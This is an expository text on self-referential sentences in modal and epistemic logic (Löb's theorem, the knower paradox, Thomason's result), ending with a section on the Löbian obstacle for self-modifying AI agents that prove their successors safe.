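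In the formal version, γ(x) is any formula with one free variable, expressing a property of sentences. Diagonalization is a mechanical operation on codes, so an arithmetical formula D(x, y) can express "y is the diagonalization of x".

1. Let α(x) be ∀y (D(x, y) → γ(y)), which means that the diagonalization of x has the property γ.
2. Let β be α(⌜α⌝), the diagonalization of α.
3. Arithmetic proves that D(⌜α⌝, y) holds for y = ⌜β⌝ and for no other y.
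4. So β, which is ∀y (D(⌜α⌝, y) → γ(y)), is provably equivalent to γ(⌜β⌝).

The lemma requires very little arithmetic. Bolander proves it in Robinson's Q, a weak theory without mathematical induction. If γ(x) is ¬K(x), the lemma yields a sentence equivalent to the statement that the agent does not know that sentence. If γ(x) is K(x) → φ, it yields a Löb sentence, "if I know this sentence, then φ". A language with arithmetic and a knowledge predicate contains both sentences, even if its designer did not intend to include them.

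Self-reference can also arise by accident. In Bolander's example, a user asks a robot to move a striped block that the robot has no information about. The robot should realize that it knows nothing about the block. But this is itself knowledge about the block, so with the truth axiom the robot's knowledge becomes inconsistent. Bolander's remedy is to define "about" more carefully.

### Adding the equivalences as axioms

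Ahrenbach keeps K and B as operators and represents a self-referential sentence by a biconditional such as ψ ↔ (B ψ → φ). We can treat ψ as a new atom and the biconditional as an axiom that fixes its meaning. If φ is a contradiction, B ψ → φ is equivalent to ¬B ψ, so "I do not believe this sentence" is a special case. By necessitation, the agent also believes the biconditional, which the proof of Löb's theorem depends on.

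The diagonal lemma proves equivalences of this kind. Here we assume them, and adding them to a logic may make it inconsistent. Once we add ψ ↔ ¬B ψ to KD45, the one-world model no longer shows that the logic is consistent, because the biconditional is false in that model. The biconditional does hold in a model with two worlds, where the only belief arrows go from each world to the other, if ψ is true at one world and false at the other. But these arrows are not transitive, so this is not a model of KD45.

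### Smullyan's reasoners

Ahrenbach takes the problem from Raymond Smullyan's "Logicians who reason about themselves" (1986). In a passage Ahrenbach quotes, Smullyan finds "a complete parallelism between logicians who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove propositions". The same formulas therefore have two readings:

| Formula | For a mathematical system | For a reasoner |
|---|---|---|
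| □φ | The system proves φ | The reasoner believes φ |
| ¬□(φ ∧ ¬φ) | The system does not prove the contradiction φ ∧ ¬φ | The reasoner does not believe the contradiction φ ∧ ¬φ |
| □φ → □□φ | If the system proves φ, it proves that it does | If the reasoner believes φ, they believe that they do |
| ψ ↔ ¬□ψ | "This sentence is not provable" | "I do not believe this sentence" |
| ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | "If this sentence is provable, then φ" | "If I believe this sentence, then φ" |

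Smullyan calls a reasoner reflexive if they can reason about sentences like those in the last two rows. Ahrenbach uses "reflective" instead, to avoid confusion with reflexive arrows. A theorem about mathematical systems also holds for any reasoner with the properties used in the theorem's proof. The proof of Löb's theorem uses axiom K, axiom 4, necessitation and the existence of Löb sentences.

Some axioms of epistemic logic have no counterpart in arithmetic. The truth axiom would become "if the system proves φ, then φ", for every φ. If φ is a contradiction, this means that the system is consistent, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Negative introspection fails for the same reason. A consistent system does not prove a contradiction, so negative introspection would let it prove that it does not, and this would prove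 its consistency.

The parallel also leaves out time. Perlis (1988) points out in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that Gödel's formula for provability describes one fixed set of axioms and goes out of date when we add another. People keep acquiring new beliefs, sometimes by thinking about the ones they have. If someone has exactly two beliefs and comes to believe that they have exactly two, they now have three, and the new belief is false.

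### Operators with the same self-reference

Montague's result persuaded many researchers that modal operators were safer than predicates, since S5 is consistent when K is an operator. Perlis objects that this comparison is unfair because only the predicates had self-reference. He shows that operators also become inconsistent when their language can describe its own substitutions.

One of Perlis's constructions adds names for sentences, a substitution function and a truth predicate to S5. An unrestricted truth predicate would be inconsistent by itself because of the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), so he uses a restricted one that is known to be consistent. With this predicate, True(⌜χ⌝) is equivalent to χ unless χ contains a directly negated truth claim, such as ¬True(⌜q⌝).

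But K True(x) now means "the agent knows that x is true", and x can be a variable, so K and "True" together work as a knowledge predicate. Substitution yields a sentence s equivalent to ¬K True(⌜s⌝). The restriction does not apply to s, because the negation is in front of K and not directly in front of "True", so True(⌜s⌝) is equivalent to s. By necessitation and distribution, K True(⌜s⌝) is then equivalent to K s, so s is equivalent to ¬K s. The truth axiom and necessitation yield a contradiction from this equivalence, without any introspection axiom.

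Perlis's other construction uses an operator Sub instead of names or a truth predicate. Sub(P, Q, A) is equivalent to P with every occurrence of A except the last replaced by Q. Let p be an atom and let N be ¬Sub(p, p, p). Then Sub(N, N, p) is equivalent to N with its first two p's replaced by N, which is ¬Sub(N, N, p). So Sub(N, N, p) is equivalent to its own negation.

This proof is shorter but shows less about knowledge, since K does not occur in it. Sub is used to assert the result of a substitution, so it acts like an unrestricted truth predicate, and the contradiction is a version of the liar paradox. The construction with the restricted truth predicate is better evidence for Perlis's claim, because S5 and that truth predicate are each consistent alone.

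According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, des Rivières and Levesque showed in 1988 that the usual principles for a knowledge predicate are consistent if we apply them only to sentences that translate formulas of modal logic. Predicates are therefore about as safe from contradiction as operators when both can express the same things.

Nicolai and Stern mention another source of paradox in languages where variables can stand for whole sentences. Suppose Mary believes that nothing she believes is true, i.e. B ∀p (B p → ¬p). If this belief were true, it would be false, because she believes it. So it is false, which means she has some other belief that is true. Logic alone therefore seems to prove that nobody can hold only this belief.

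### Common knowledge

Ahrenbach argues that defenders of S5 and KD45 cannot simply exclude self-referential sentences, because they often include common knowledge, which he regards as self-referential already. For two agents, the principle for "it is common knowledge that φ" is

C φ ↔ (φ ∧ K_1 C φ ∧ K_2 C φ)

Ahrenbach's gloss is "φ, and everybody knows this sentence".

C φ appears on both sides, but on the right it occurs positively, because it is not under any negation. In the Löb sentence ψ ↔ (K ψ → φ), the ψ on the right occurs negatively, because K ψ → φ is equivalent to ¬K ψ ∨ φ. This difference affects whether any set of worlds exists where the sentence could be true.

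To find the worlds where C φ is true, we first discard every world where φ is false. We then keep discarding worlds that have a knowledge arrow to a discarded world, until no such worlds remain. For example, suppose there are two pilots and five worlds, and φ is false only at world 4. The first pilot cannot tell world 1 from world 2, or world 3 from world 4. The second pilot cannot tell world 2 from world 3. Each pilot can tell every other pair of worlds apart.

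| Round | World to discard | Reason | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | φ is false | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 2 | 3 | The first pilot cannot rule out world 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 3 | 2 | The second pilot cannot rule out world 3 | 1, 5 |
| 4 | 1 | The first pilot cannot rule out world 2 | 5 |

So φ is common knowledge only at world 5, although both pilots know it at world 1. The procedure works because discarding a world never makes the right-hand side true where it was false, so no discarded world has to be restored. This property, called monotonicity, holds for every definition in which the new sentence occurs only positively. The modal μ-calculus is the language that allows all such definitions.

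The same procedure fails for "I do not know this sentence". In the one-world model, suppose the sentence is true. Then the agent knows it, which makes it false, so we discard the world. But then the agent does not know the sentence, which makes it true, so we must restore the world, and the cycle repeats forever. A Löb sentence causes the same cycle in this model if φ is false.

The one-world model also shows that a logic can have common knowledge without having Löb sentences, so Ahrenbach's inference from the first to the second is invalid. In this model, C φ and K φ are both equivalent to φ, so the principle for common knowledge holds and S5 remains consistent with it. But ψ ↔ ¬K ψ is false for every formula ψ, including formulas that contain C.

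Ahrenbach's conclusion is more plausible for languages with a knowledge predicate. Bolander points out that an operator language needs a new operator and new axioms for common knowledge, but a predicate language can define common knowledge from K. That definition relies on coding sentences in arithmetic, which also gives us the diagonal lemma. Even there, though, the Löb sentences come from the coding rather than from common knowledge itself.

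### Should the language allow these sentences?

Ahrenbach also argues that people can understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", so a logic of human knowledge should include them. Perlis thinks that a reasoner must be able to talk about its own language, because otherwise it could not understand someone asking why it had said "Mr. Smith" instead of "John". Nicolai and Stern call it "hardly satisfactory" to ban self-reference, because the resulting theories do not fit natural language.

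These are good reasons to want such sentences in the language, but they do not show which axioms the sentences obey. People also understand "this sentence is not true", yet many philosophers conclude that it is neither true nor false. When we add ψ ↔ ¬K ψ to S5, we assume that ψ has a truth value and that all the usual axioms for knowledge apply to it, but a person can understand ψ without accepting these assumptions.

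A designer may also choose a language without these sentences. S5 and KD45 are then consistent, as the one-world model shows. Ahrenbach accepts that this avoids the contradiction, but objects that the logic no longer applies to human-like agents. For many purposes, excluding the sentences hardly matters. The analysis of Air France 447, for example, needs only sentences about the aircraft and what the pilot knows and believes about it. The exclusion is harder to justify for an agent that reasons about arithmetic or computer programs, because the tools it needs also allow it to construct Löb sentences.

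Excluding the sentences does not remove every difficulty either. Suppose an engineer connects a lamp to a brain scanner so that the lamp is on exactly when the pilot does not believe that it is on. Let p be an ordinary atom meaning "the lamp is on". The wiring makes p ↔ ¬B p true, but a pilot who obeys KD45 cannot believe it. Suppose she did. If she believes p, she believes that she believes it, and so believes that the lamp is off. If she does not believe p, she believes that she does not, and so believes that the lamp is on. KD45 therefore proves ¬B(p ↔ ¬B p), although a real pilot could read the wiring diagram and believe the biconditional.

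## Löb's theorem and the knower paradox, step by step

Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the statement that arithmetic does not prove it, and if arithmetic is consistent, arithmetic does not prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H equivalent to the statement that arithmetic *does* prove H. He wanted to know whether H is provable or independent, meaning that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes it. The equivalence alone does not seem to settle this, since H is true if arithmetic proves it and false otherwise, and neither case looks absurd.

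Martin Löb answered the question in 1955 by isolating some natural conditions on provability and showing that H is provable under them, as *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) recounts. His general result, as stated in *A note on derivability conditions* (2019), is that a system that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" also proves φ. Half of Henkin's equivalence is "if H is provable, then H", so arithmetic proves H. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) draws the same corollary and derives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem by letting φ be a contradiction.

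### The derivation

In modal notation, Löb's theorem is □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Let ψ be a Löb sentence for φ, meaning that ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) is a theorem, either by the diagonal lemma or because we added it as an axiom.

| Line | Formula | How it follows | Conditions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Assumed | Löb sentence |
| 2 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Put line 1, left to right, in a box and distribute | Necessitation, axiom K |
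| 3 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Distribute the box on the right of line 2 | Axiom K |
| 4 | □ψ → □□ψ | Positive introspection for ψ | Axiom 4 |
| 5 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 3 and 4 | |
| 6 | (□φ → φ) → (□ψ → φ) | Line 5 | |
| 7 | (□φ → φ) → ψ | Line 6 and line 1, right to left | Löb sentence |
| 8 | □(□φ → φ) → □ψ | Put line 7 in a box and distribute | Necessitation, axiom K |
| 9 | □(□φ → φ) → □φ | Lines 8 and 5 | |

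Ahrenbach gives a twelve-line version that derives □φ from the assumption □(□φ → φ). He calls the four items in the last column the Löb conditions. Logicians who work on arithmetic often leave the Löb sentence off the list because the diagonal lemma guarantees that it exists.

The derivation is standard and constructive. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) shows how to extract a computable function from a similar derivation. The function turns any proof of "if σ is provable, then σ" into a proof of σ.

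### A pilot who trusts herself

Now let □ be belief. Suppose a pilot's beliefs obey axiom K, axiom 4 and necessitation, and she believes that if she believes the runway is free, then it is free. She considers the sentence ψ, "If I believe this sentence, the runway is free", and reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I believe ψ. Then I believe that if I believe ψ, the runway is free.
2. By positive introspection, I also believe that I believe ψ. So I believe that the runway is free.
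3. I am right about the runway if I have a belief about it, so the runway is free.
4. I have now shown that if I believe ψ, the runway is free. But that is what ψ means, so ψ is true, and I believe it.
5. By steps 1 to 3, the runway is free.

She has not looked at the runway. If she trusts herself equally about "the runway is blocked", she can use another Löb sentence to conclude that it is blocked. A believer of this kind can therefore trust herself about φ only if she already believes φ. Ahrenbach notes that Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners modest because they are confident in particular beliefs they have good reasons for, but not in their beliefs generally.

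KD45 proves B(B φ → φ) for every φ, so it makes an agent immodest. This caused no problem for the pilot in the fog, because her model has no Löb sentence for "the runway is blocked". If we require the model to have one, her immodesty commits her to believing whatever she trusts herself about.

### S5, S4 and KD45 with Löb sentences

For knowledge, the trouble starts with the truth axiom. Suppose we add a Löb sentence for every φ to S4:

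1. K φ → φ. This is the truth axiom.
2. K(K φ → φ). Necessitation on line 1.
3. K φ. Löb's theorem and line 2.
4. φ. Lines 1 and 3.

The agent knows every sentence, and every sentence, including contradictions, is a theorem. S5 fails in the same way, because axiom 4 follows from T and 5. Ahrenbach treats this as a reductio showing that S5 cannot be the logic of knowledge for an agent whose expressive power exceeds that of arithmetic.

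Belief has no truth axiom, but belief consistency is enough. Write ⊥ for a contradiction such as p ∧ ¬p. In KD45 with Löb sentences:

1. ¬B ⊥. An agent that believed ⊥ would believe both p and ¬p, which belief consistency forbids.
2. B ⊥ → ⊥. This is line 1 in another form, since an implication with a false "if" part is true.
3. B(B ⊥ → ⊥). Necessitation on line 2.
4. B ⊥. Löb's theorem and line 3.

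Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other. Ahrenbach calls this the Consistency Disaster and compares it to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, with the agent in place of arithmetic. An agent that is certain of its own consistency is inconsistent. The proof does not use negative introspection, so dropping only that axiom from KD45 would not remove the contradiction.

### The combined systems

Ahrenbach shows that Kraus and Lehmann's logic fails for both operators. Its knowledge operator is S5, and its belief operator satisfies all of KD45. The agent's beliefs would still be contradictory even if we gave up the truth axiom for knowledge, because the derivation of positive introspection for belief does not use that axiom. Stalnaker's system also fails for both operators, since its knowledge operator includes S4 and its belief operator includes KD45.

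Ahrenbach does not apply the test to DASL, his own earlier logic, but it fails as well. DASL's axioms for belief are exactly those of KD45, so with Löb sentences it proves that the pilot of Air France 447 believed that his input was safe and also that it was not. Removing axiom 4 from the list would change nothing. By Strong Belief, whoever believes φ believes that they know φ, and since knowledge implies belief, they believe that they believe φ. (In the 2024 paper Ahrenbach points out this consequence of Strong Belief himself, and gives it as a reason to weaken the axiom.)

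The knower paradox, discussed below, shows that DASL's knowledge operator is no safer, even though the operator has no introspection axioms and the derivation of Löb's theorem needs axiom 4.

### What "unsound" means here

Ahrenbach says that a logic *crashes* if its axioms derive Löb's theorem for at least one operator whose accessibility relation is serial or reflexive. He proves that any logic that crashes is unsound, by an argument like the one for KD45.

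No serial frame validates Löb's formula. If p is false at every world of a serial frame, □p is also false at every world, because each world has an arrow to a world where p is false. Then □p → p is true at every world, and so is □(□p → p), which makes Löb's formula for p false at every world. Every reflexive frame is serial, so no reflexive frame validates the formula either.

S5 and KD45 are both sound for their usual frames, and Ahrenbach's theorem does not show otherwise. By the argument just given, neither logic proves Löb's formula, so S5 does not crash by Ahrenbach's definition. S5 together with a Löb sentence for every φ does crash, and that combination is inconsistent, since it proves everything.

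The Löb sentences are also consistent by themselves. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (Ghari, 2014) adds to various modal logics an operator that produces a sentence equivalent to any given description of itself, as long as the sentence occurs in the description only inside a box. This makes every normal logic that contains T, or both D and 4, inconsistent, but K4, which has only axioms K and 4, remains consistent. Craig Smoryński showed, as Ghari notes, that the enlarged K4 proves the same ordinary modal formulas as GL, the logic that has Löb's formula as an axiom. Robert Solovay showed that the theorems of GL are exactly the modal formulas that Peano arithmetic proves under every interpretation of the atoms, with □ as provability. An agent whose beliefs behave like arithmetic's theorems can therefore reason about Löb sentences without contradiction, but its logic cannot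 include the principle that its beliefs are true, or even that they are consistent.

### The knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague had found a related problem for knowledge in 1960, while studying the surprise test. A teacher announces a surprise test for either Wednesday or Friday. A student objects that it cannot be on Friday, because by Thursday she would expect it. She adds that it cannot be on Wednesday either, because with Friday excluded she would expect it then. Ghari describes how the puzzle can be shortened to a self-referential version with one possible day, which is roughly "Unless you know that this statement is false, you will have a test tomorrow, but you can't know that from this statement." Removing that day too leaves only "You know that this statement is false."

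In symbols, this is a sentence κ with κ ↔ K ¬κ. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, states the theorem that Kaplan and Montague proved with it. A theory that extends Peano arithmetic is inconsistent if its knowledge predicate meets three conditions: whatever the agent knows is true, the agent knows each instance of this principle, and the agent knows whatever arithmetic can deduce from something it knows. The proof is short:

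1. (K ¬κ → ¬κ) → ¬κ. If κ were true, the agent would know ¬κ, and by the "if" part κ would be false. Arithmetic proves this line.
2. K(K ¬κ → ¬κ). The agent knows that its knowledge is true.
3. K ¬κ. From lines 1 and 2, because the agent's knowledge includes what follows from it.
4. κ. From line 3, by the definition of κ.
5. ¬κ. From line 3, because knowledge is true.

Montague simplified the result in 1963. He used a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence", and replaced the last two conditions with necessitation. Ghari gives the proof in seven lines, which for an operator come down to these:

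1. ψ ↔ ¬K ψ. Assumed as a theorem.
2. K ψ → ψ. This is the truth axiom.
3. ¬K ψ. By lines 1 and 2, K ψ implies its own negation.
4. ψ. From lines 1 and 3.
5. K ψ. Necessitation on line 4, which contradicts line 3.

Suppose the sentence is "The pilot does not know this sentence." If she knew it, it would be true, and so she would not know it. She therefore does not know it, so it is true. But we have just proved the sentence, and a pilot who can follow the proof knows it too, which is a contradiction.

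The argument uses neither axiom 4 nor axiom K. Giving up positive introspection, as Williamson recommends on other grounds, therefore does not block it, and neither does giving up logical omniscience if the agent still knows whatever the logic proves. DASL's knowledge operator has the truth axiom and necessitation, so adding ψ ↔ ¬K ψ makes that part of the logic inconsistent as well. The sentence ψ is the Löb sentence for ⊥, but Löb's theorem is not needed for knowledge, because this shorter argument already shows that S4 and S5 become inconsistent when the equivalence is added.

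### Knowing that one's knowledge is true

The proof of ψ depends on the truth axiom, so an agent can follow it only if the agent knows that its own knowledge is true. Kaplan and Montague listed this as a separate condition, but in Montague's version the single use of necessitation in line 5 supplies it.

In *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*, Alexander and Pedersen (2023) treat knowledge as an operator, add κ ↔ K ¬κ as an axiom, and confirm that it is inconsistent with the combination of the truth axiom, axiom K and closure of the theory under K. They then keep the truth axiom but no longer require the agent to know it, which makes the theory consistent, even with axiom 4 added. In their model, the agent knows exactly what follows from the theory without the truth axiom. Everything it knows is true, but it cannot prove that. The model is not a Kripke model, because necessitation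 holds in all Kripke models.

*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) connects this position with Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective mathematical knowledge. A mathematician might be convinced, perhaps on empirical grounds, that everything she can prove is true, yet doubt that mathematics can prove this. This reasonably describes how people trust arithmetic, but it fits knowledge of everyday facts less naturally, because most people who understand the word "know" realize that what they know is true.

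### When the biconditional is merely known

Montague's argument treats ψ ↔ ¬K ψ as a theorem, but it is enough for the agent to know it. The following derivation uses only the truth axiom, axiom K and necessitation, with no added sentences, and ψ can be any formula:

1. (ψ ↔ ¬K ψ) → ψ. If ψ were false, the biconditional would make K ψ true, and then ψ would be true after all.
2. K(ψ ↔ ¬K ψ) → K ψ. Necessitation on line 1, then axiom K.
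3. K(ψ ↔ ¬K ψ) → (ψ ↔ ¬K ψ). This is the truth axiom.
4. K(ψ ↔ ¬K ψ) → ¬K ψ. By lines 3 and 1, the biconditional and ψ are both true, so K ψ is false.
5. ¬K(ψ ↔ ¬K ψ). From lines 2 and 4.

So in S5, S4 and DASL, no agent knows such a biconditional, even when ψ is an ordinary fact. Suppose the engineer with the brain scanner now wires the lamp to be on exactly when the pilot does not *know* that it is on. The pilot cannot know how the lamp is wired, however clearly the engineer explains it. Unlike the corresponding argument for belief in KD45, this argument does not rely on introspection.

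The wiring causes no contradiction as long as the pilot does not know about it. Suppose world 1 has knowledge arrows to itself and to world 2, and world 2 has an arrow only to itself. The lamp is on at world 1 and off at world 2, where the engineer never connected it. At world 1 the pilot does not know that the lamp is on, so the biconditional is true there. But she cannot rule out world 2, where the biconditional is false, so she does not know the biconditional.

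Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, derives a contradiction from □(q ↔ ¬□q) in any system with the truth axiom. He emphasizes that he never uses necessitation, but his proof applies the truth axiom at a second world, accessible from the first, which has the same effect as assuming that the agent knows its knowledge is true. Parent concludes that the familiar soundness proofs for these systems may start from inconsistent premises, since he thinks nothing in modal logic forbids his definition of q. This doesn't follow, because line 5 is true at every world of every reflexive model, so the truth clauses do forbid the definition. Adding the definition to S5 gives an inconsistent system, just as adding p ∧ ¬p would, but S5 itself is still sound.

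### Thomason's result for belief

A natural response to the knower paradox is to retreat from knowledge to belief, which can be false. In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that this does not help an agent that trusts its own beliefs. Perlis lists his four conditions on a belief predicate:

- If the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.
- The agent believes, of each φ, that if it believes φ, then φ is true.
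- The agent believes every valid sentence.
- If the agent believes an implication and its "if" part, it believes its "then" part.

If such an agent also believes a suitable theory of arithmetic, it believes every sentence. The sentence from the surprise test, with belief in place of knowledge, gives a quick proof for an operator. Let the agent believe κ ↔ B ¬κ:

1. B(B ¬κ → ¬κ). The agent trusts itself about ¬κ.
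2. B(κ → ¬κ). The agent believes that κ implies B ¬κ, and by line 1 that B ¬κ implies ¬κ.
3. B ¬κ. From line 2, because a sentence that implies its own negation is false.
4. B B ¬κ. From line 3, by positive introspection.
5. B κ. From line 4 and the biconditional.
6. B φ, for any φ. From lines 3 and 5, because everything follows from a contradiction.

Line 3 is already a problem, because if the biconditional is true as well as believed, then B ¬κ makes κ true and the agent's belief in ¬κ false. This error comes from the agent's trust in its own belief about κ, and this part of the proof doesn't need positive introspection. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* says of the knower paradox that mere belief in one's soundness is "already deadly—even without soundness itself".

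Perlis blames the second condition, by which the agent judges all its beliefs at once. That judgment is itself a new belief and leads to others, which the agent has also vouched for. He thinks introspection is better described in layers, with each judgment covering only earlier beliefs.

Thomason's conclusion is about the agent, not the theory that describes it. A theory can consistently describe an agent that believes everything. The theory becomes inconsistent only if it also includes belief consistency.

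Negative introspection alone yields Thomason's second condition, by the same proof by cases that gave B(B φ → φ) in KD45. With Löb sentences, an agent with both positive and negative introspection therefore knows every sentence, even if we give up the truth axiom for knowledge. The resulting logic is consistent but not useful. This is a problem for Ahrenbach's remark that without the truth axiom, both kinds of introspection could "live harmoniously with self-reference".

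The argument does not need positive introspection (axiom 4). If the biconditional is a theorem and the operator obeys necessitation and axiom 5, then line 3 is also a theorem, and necessitation gives line 4. The problem therefore arises for an agent with consistent beliefs and negative introspection.

### Minimal inconsistent sets

With positive introspection, we can also derive a contradiction without Löb's theorem. Ghari calls the result the believer paradox. Let ψ be a sentence for which ψ ↔ ¬B ψ is a theorem. If the agent believes ψ, it believes that it does not believe ψ, and by axiom 4 it also believes that it believes ψ. Belief consistency forbids this, so the agent does not believe ψ. Then ψ is true, and since we have proved ψ, necessitation implies that the agent believes it, which is a contradiction.

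Each row of the table below is a minimal inconsistent set, so dropping any one entry makes the rest consistent. For the first row, an agent that knows nothing satisfies the truth axiom and the biconditional, and an agent that knows everything satisfies necessitation and the biconditional. For the fourth and fifth rows, a world without belief arrows satisfies everything except belief consistency. Two worlds, each with one belief arrow, pointing to the other, satisfy everything except the introspection axioms if ψ is true at exactly one of them.

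| Operator | Principles | Self-referential premise | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Truth axiom, necessitation | ψ ↔ ¬K ψ is a theorem | Montague |
| Knowledge | Truth axiom, axiom K, necessitation | The agent knows ψ ↔ ¬K ψ | Five-line derivation above |
| Knowledge | Truth axiom, knowledge of the truth axiom, closure under proof | κ ↔ K ¬κ is a theorem | Kaplan and Montague |
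| Belief | Belief consistency, axiom K, necessitation, axiom 4 | ψ ↔ ¬B ψ is a theorem | Believer paradox |
| Belief | Belief consistency, axiom K, necessitation, axiom 5 | ψ ↔ ¬B ψ is a theorem | Thomason's argument, with axiom 5 supplying the trust |
| Belief | Belief consistency, Thomason's four conditions | The agent believes κ ↔ B ¬κ | Thomason |

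## Agents that act only on what they can show to be safe

Thomason's agent vouches for all its own beliefs. An agent that builds its own successor has to vouch for the successor's beliefs in much the same way, because the successor will act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". Their agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to the draft's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the most straightforward way to formalize this leads to a Gödelian difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle or Löb's Obstacle.

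### A two-step example

Suppose a flight computer can replace its own program. It reasons in a theory T that includes arithmetic, and it does something only if it has found a proof in T that doing so is safe. Today it must decide whether to install a new version with the same theory and the same rule. Tomorrow the new version will choose a control input. Today's version might argue:

1. The new version will make an input b only if T proves that b is safe. (Today's version can prove this by inspecting the new program.)
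2. For every input b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So whatever input the new version makes will be safe, and it is safe to install it.

The problem is line 2. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only if T already proves that b is safe. So if T proved line 2, it would prove that every input is safe, including a dive into the ground. If T is consistent and proves that some input is unsafe, it cannot prove line 2, so today's version has to reject a program that follows the same rule as today's version.

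The computer would not need line 2 if it could work out today which input the new version will make and prove that this input is safe. But then the new version would be no better at choosing inputs than the old one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call this the Vingean principle in *Understanding Trust* (2025). For example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, or they could have played as well as it did, but they knew from its code that its moves were aimed at winning.

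*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applies the same argument to an agent that compares expected utilities. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback action if the proof is invalid.

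Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. But the agent cannot use this reasoning to approve a successor of the same design, because T would have to prove that its own theorems about expected utility are true. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. Keeping the present program also counts as choosing a successor in this framework, so the agent cannot justify leaving itself unchanged either.

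Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. A Gödel machine cannot prove that a successor with the same theory is consistent. It also cannot prove that a given rewrite is better than its fallback, which is to continue as a Gödel machine. This is because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine can "verify" any policy, including the best one.

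### Descending trust

Line 2 causes no trouble if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. These theories are all consistent, assuming ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large set.

| Theory today | Successor's theory | Can today's version prove line 2? |
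|---|---|---|
| T₁ | T₀ | Yes, it is an axiom of T₁ |
| T₀ | T₀ | Only if T₀ proves that every input is safe |
| T₀ | T₁ | Only if T₀ proves that every input is safe |

The last row follows from the middle one. T₁ proves everything that T₀ proves, so if T₀ could prove that whatever T₁ proves safe is safe, it could prove the same about itself. Arbital's *Löbstacle* gives a similar argument about consistency. An agent that adds axioms to its theory should first prove that the larger theory is consistent. But this would also prove that the smaller theory is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if the agent is reasoning in the smaller theory.

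Each agent can therefore trust only a successor that uses a weaker theory. An agent that starts with T₇ and relies on this argument reaches T₀ after seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory. Each version can prove less than the one before, which is the reverse of what self-improvement should do.

They describe a more promising sequence of theories that never ends. Each theory proves only true statements. Each also proves that the next theory's theorems are true, but only those of the form "for all times t, such-and-such holds up to t", where we can check each case by computation. For example, the case for time t might be "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world." An agent that only needs to trust its successors about such statements can justify rewriting itself any number of times. No theory in the sequence proves this about its own theorems, so Löb's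 theorem does not apply.

Only some goals have the form this restriction requires. "The computer never stalls the aircraft" does, and so does "the aircraft lands within three hours", which we can check directly. "The aircraft eventually lands" does not, because no finite amount of flying could refute it. The next paradox is about goals of this last kind.

### The procrastination paradox

In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It trusts its own future reasoning, so it thinks, "If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have found a proof that I will press it later. Either way I will press it, so I can wait." The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

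The agent that uses plain ZFC does better. It cannot prove that its future proofs are correct, so it cannot justify waiting and falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and that any fix for the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back.

One repair, Marcello's Waterfall, fails for this reason, according to a list of open problems titled *Vingean Reflection*. An agent using it believes that its future self will achieve the goal, so it is willing to put the goal off indefinitely. Two other repairs, Parametric Polymorphism and the Consistency Waterfall, avoid the paradox. A 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, also titled *Vingean Reflection*, treats all this as part of the larger question of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

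Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that states the problem in general terms. If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then the theories have only nonstandard models. This means they can be true only of number systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary natural number.

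The button example helps explain why. Suppose the agent at step n uses the nth theory and waits if this theory proves that the agent will press the button later. Each theory proves, for any given statement, that the statement is true if the next theory proves it. The reasoning above therefore gives such a proof at every step, and the agent always waits. So every theory in the series proves that the agent will press the button, although the agent never presses it at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. The theorem can be true only in a model with a step that comes after all of these. The endless chain in the previous part avoids this problem because its theories do not prove that statements like "the agent will press the button at some time" are true if another theory in the chain proves them.

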